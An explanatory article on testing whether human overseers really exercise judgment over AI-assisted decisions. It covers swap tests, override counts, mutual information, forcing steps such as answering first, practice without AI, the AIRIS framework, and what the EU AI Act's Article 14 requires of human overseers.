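The 5 changes in the top row are ordinary inconsistency. Replacing Anna adds very few more, although she and Ben hold quite different views when they work alone. Replacing the model adds far more, so in this example the model has more influence on who gets a grant than the person whose name is on the decision. In practice, Anna would remember the applications from the first round, so a tester would need to randomly assign many similar people to the models.

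The solo comparison is essential. Without it, one can't tell whether Anna and Ben agree simply because they had the same training, or whether two versions of one model barely differ. Swapping also can't show where judgment lies when the facts determine the answer, since any competent person with any competent model will convert pounds to kilograms the same way.

Anna may still be in control even when the model has a large effect on her decisions. If model Y's output shows that 20 applications break the fund's rules, she has good reason to change her mind. So the tester has to ask her why her decisions changed and check whether her reasons hold up. The results won't show the judgment of the trustees who wrote the rules, because those rules stay the same throughout.

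The experiments with opinionated writing assistants were half of a swap test. The researchers randomly varied the assistant and found that people's opinions changed with it, but they did not compare this with the effect of changing the writer.

### Count the departures, and check them

The simplest test is to record what the AI suggested and what the person decided, then count how often they differ. The count means little without checking which of them was right. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 10 wrong, and two reviewers each overrule it 10 times. The first overrules the 10 wrong answers and ends with 100 right. The second overrules one wrong answer and nine right ones, and ends with 82 right.

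Gutoreva and colleagues cite a framework that distinguishes two kinds of loss. *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, while *discrimination loss* comes from failing to recognise the particular cases where the AI is better. The two reviewers overrule the AI equally often, so they differ only in discrimination loss.

The count is also worth repeating over time. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Bauer and others in which people made repeated decisions with a machine-learning aid. Over the rounds, participants became less likely to overrule its wrong predictions. When the researchers removed the aid without warning, participants did worse than people who had never had it. Those who happened to see the aid make a mistake early relied on it less and showed no such loss.

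A person who agrees with an AI may have deferred to it or may have reached the same answer alone. A tester can find out which by asking for the person's answer before showing the AI's. The experts in *EduPanel* rarely revised their ratings, and on 81% of the items where the AI was correct, none of them changed anything. They may have been stubborn or may already have agreed with the AI.

Counting how often people depart from the AI's suggestions also misses influence that comes before the decision. A writer who rejects every suggestion may still end up writing about the topics the AI raised.

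### Why mutual information can't show who leads

Gutoreva and colleagues suggest two ways to measure how closely a person and an AI are coupled. One is how far the person's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. The other is mutual information, or how much their decisions reveal about each other. For a person's decisions *h* and an AI's decisions *a*, it is

I(H; A) = Σ p(h, a) log₂ [ p(h, a) / ( p(h) p(a) ) ]

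where p(h, a) is how often a particular pair of decisions occurs together, p(h) and p(a) are how often each occurs overall, and the sum runs over all possible pairs. Exchanging *h* and *a* leaves the formula unchanged, which is why it can't show who leads. The result can also be high when neither leads, if both follow the same rulebook without seeing each other's answers.

The measure also can't distinguish agreement from opposition. Suppose a person and an AI each answer yes to half of the questions. If they agree on 90% of the questions, the mutual information between their answers is about 0.53 bits per question. It is the same if they disagree on 90%, because the AI's answer predicts the person's equally well.

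Timing can help show who is leading, since a leader usually moves before a follower. But a model may answer first only because it reads the same report faster, and a person who answers later may have reached the conclusion independently. A more reliable test is to change the AI's suggestions at random and see whether the person's decisions change with them, then do the reverse. Mutual information could still show whether a pair is becoming more closely coupled from month to month. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that measuring ideas such as co-regulation remains an open challenge.

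### Answering first, and other forcing steps

If the tests show that people are following the AI, an organisation can add a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts quick acceptance of the AI's answers. For example, people may have to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's.

The best-known experiment is by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient that contributed most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait, or ask for the suggestion. The analysis covered 199 people, and these are the shares of answers that identified the right ingredient:

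| Questions | No AI | AI suggestion at once | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Those the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing steps kept the AI's overall benefit and recovered nearly half of what people lost when the AI was wrong. People without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. The three kinds of step didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short delay.

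People rated the system as more complex with a forcing step (2.95 out of 5) than without one (2.64), though they didn't find the task any harder. The more people liked and trusted the AI, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong, so a company that designs its assistant to please users may make them worse at catching its mistakes. On the full task, which included choosing a good replacement, the forcing steps clearly helped only people who enjoy thinking hard.

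More recent results are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested 214 people on writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants identified the assumptions behind the plan, some worked out what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not add to mental load, but participants thought the what-if question was more helpful. Doing both may be no better than doing one, and is possibly worse.

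*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a less encouraging study, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 participants' psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. The steps were least effective for participants who don't enjoy thinking hard. One possible reason for the failure is that people can use a pause to check their answer immediately against a meal photograph, but not to find out whether a patient will become violent.

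### Evidence and reviewers from outside

An assistant can also point people to evidence it did not produce, such as the original scan behind its summary, but this helps only if checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task without it.

The fact-checking experiment comes closest to measuring the value of evidence separate from the AI. People did better with search results and quotations than with the AI's verdict, but the AI had found that material too, so the experiment doesn't show how much entirely separate evidence would add. Spot checks against original documents would provide such evidence, but they take time.

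Another option is to bring in a reviewer who has taken no part in the work, like the evaluator on a ship's bridge. This person hasn't been reading the AI's explanations. The October 2026 results suggest that this could matter a lot, since people who had seen a model's candidate answers corrected far fewer of its errors than unassisted people did. The advantage disappears if the reviewer starts by asking the same AI for a summary.

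*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and need to supervise while the agent is running. But someone who follows every step may gradually adopt the agent's view of the problem. One compromise is for one person to direct the agent while another watches the log and can pause it, though the organisation then has to pay for two people.

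### Practice without the AI

Outside reviewers are useful only if they can still do the judging, which takes practice. Some industries already require a minimum amount of it. Gan and Gan report that American reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before resuming. Airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type in the previous 90 days.

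There is some evidence for such rules. In a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying was a better predictor of how well they flew an approach by hand than total experience was. The study was observational, so more skilled pilots might also have been flying more. Organisations also have to check that people practise the right thing, because someone can log hours in a cockpit while the autopilot does most of the flying. In 2016, US government auditors found that the aviation regulator was not in a good position to know how often pilots flew by hand.

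People have to practise checking before they need the skill. In Gan and Gan's example, an organisation loses 10% of its checking skill in each period, and new training takes four periods to become effective. To stay above the minimum skill it needs, the organisation must start about 37% above that minimum, since 1.37 × 0.9³ is roughly 1. Retraining people only after the AI fails would not protect the decisions they make before the training takes effect.

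This reserve costs money, because people work more slowly without AI. In the same model, guaranteeing that people could always detect at least half of the errors raised costs by about 15% for the organisation with the best checker, but added nothing with the two less informative checkers. During an outage, people can also catch more errors, without any added skill, by objecting more readily. In the model, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection from 21.5% to 50.6%.

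### Assistants that ask instead of answer

An assistant can also leave the answer to the person and ask questions about it, as in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment. Kuhn and colleagues cite a study by Pi and others in which some learners looked for the errors in their own work before getting feedback from an AI. Those learners learned substantially more than learners whose errors the AI pointed out.

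People can also use an ordinary assistant in this way. Kuhn and colleagues report that in the removal experiments, 61% of those with AI had used it mainly to get solutions, and they later did worse alone than they had at the start. The 27% who had used it for hints and clarification did better. The groups had started out equally good, but people had chosen for themselves how to use the AI.

Answering a question takes longer than accepting a suggestion, and someone in a hurry can switch to an assistant that gives answers. Questions can also steer people. If an assistant asks a town council about the cost of a new library but never about who would use it, the councillors may write every word of their report and still reach the conclusion those questions favoured. A swap test could detect this influence by comparing councils whose assistants ask different questions.

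### Deciding when to step in

All of these designs cost something, so using them on every decision would be wasteful. An extra minute on each of 100 decisions a day takes an hour and 40 minutes. In August 2026, Kuhn and colleagues proposed a framework called AIRIS, which would reserve such steps for moments when control seems to be shifting to the AI. They have no objection to delegating routine work. They worry about delegating the thinking that produces understanding, and describe seven ways this can happen:

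| Mechanism | What happens | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Control redistribution | The AI takes over steps the person used to think through | All five, especially Anticipate |
| Germane effort attenuation | The person assesses ready-made explanations instead of building them | Anticipate, Synthesize |
| Calibration drift | Confidence no longer matches understanding | Reflect |
| Delegation drift | The person turns to the AI earlier and earlier | Anticipate, Interrogate |
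| Representational passivity | The person looks at a graph or equation without relating it to anything else | Integrate, Synthesize |
| Dual-threshold instability | Errors rise sharply when the person's engagement and the AI's reliability are both too low | Anticipate, Reflect |
| Motivational-affective drift | The person becomes less willing to make an effort | Anticipate, Synthesize |

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the five remedies with a student who wants to know why a thrown object travels farthest at an angle of 45 degrees. The student first predicts the reason (Anticipate), then has the AI derive the equation and compares it with that prediction (Interrogate). Next, the student checks for differences, such as the range depending on sin(2θ), where θ is the launch angle (Reflect). The student then graphs the range (Integrate) and writes an explanation in their own words (Synthesize).

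Kuhn and colleagues propose intervening when a person's confidence differs sharply from their results on short questions answered without AI, when they consult the AI before stating any idea of their own, or when they go straight from its answer to finishing the task. A teacher, the software or the person could intervene. To check whether the intervention worked, the researchers would test what people can do without the AI afterwards.

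The paper has no new data and presents the seven mechanisms as hypotheses. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that direct tests of dual-threshold instability are scarce. The existing evidence supports the advice to think before consulting the AI more strongly than it supports the whole scheme. The triggers could misfire, because an expert who accepts a routine answer in three seconds looks much like a novice who hasn't read it. People might also come to rely on software that watches for lapses. Kuhn and colleagues recognize this danger and prefer a system that shows people the warning signs to one that quietly intervenes.

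They also argue that reviewing an AI's output isn't enough. They compare a peer reviewer who reconstructs a paper's argument with one who checks only whether it sounds plausible. Both have reviewed the paper, but only the first has exercised judgment. This argument is convincing in the case of students, who do the work to learn, but less so for a company that wants its invoices to be correct and has a reliable way to check them.

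### What the EU's AI Act asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, but the requirement does not apply yet. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

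The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. It lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Each of the four tests could supply some evidence, but not about everything on the list:

| Overseers must be able to | Most relevant test | What it leaves open |
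|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and detect anomalies | Planted errors | How many catches are enough |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Departures when the AI is wrong | Whether those who follow it were unaware of the bias |
| Interpret the output correctly | Planted errors | Whether they would understand unfamiliar cases |
| Decide not to use the system, or overrule it | Removal and departures | Whether their employer would let them |
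| Stop the system safely | None of the four | A drill with the stop button would be better |

None of the tests would establish compliance with Article 14, which is about what the system enables people to do and sets no minimum catch rate. A poor score might also be the employer's fault rather than the provider's. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how those people should keep their competence when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that competence.

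Bad results could be more informative than good ones. If well-trained reviewers with plenty of time missed nearly every serious planted error, a provider would struggle to argue that people could effectively oversee the system. A removal test could raise similar doubts, because the right to decide not to use a system means little to someone who can no longer do the job without it. Official technical standards may eventually include more detail on how to measure effective oversight. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published, and it covers providers' quality management.

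Article 14 comes closest to requiring independent checks in its rule for systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control. The rule doesn't require them to look at the evidence before seeing the AI's result. Planting false matches would show how much the second person adds. If each person misses 30% of them and their errors are independent, about 9% should get past both. If 25% get past both, the two people are probably relying on the same thing.
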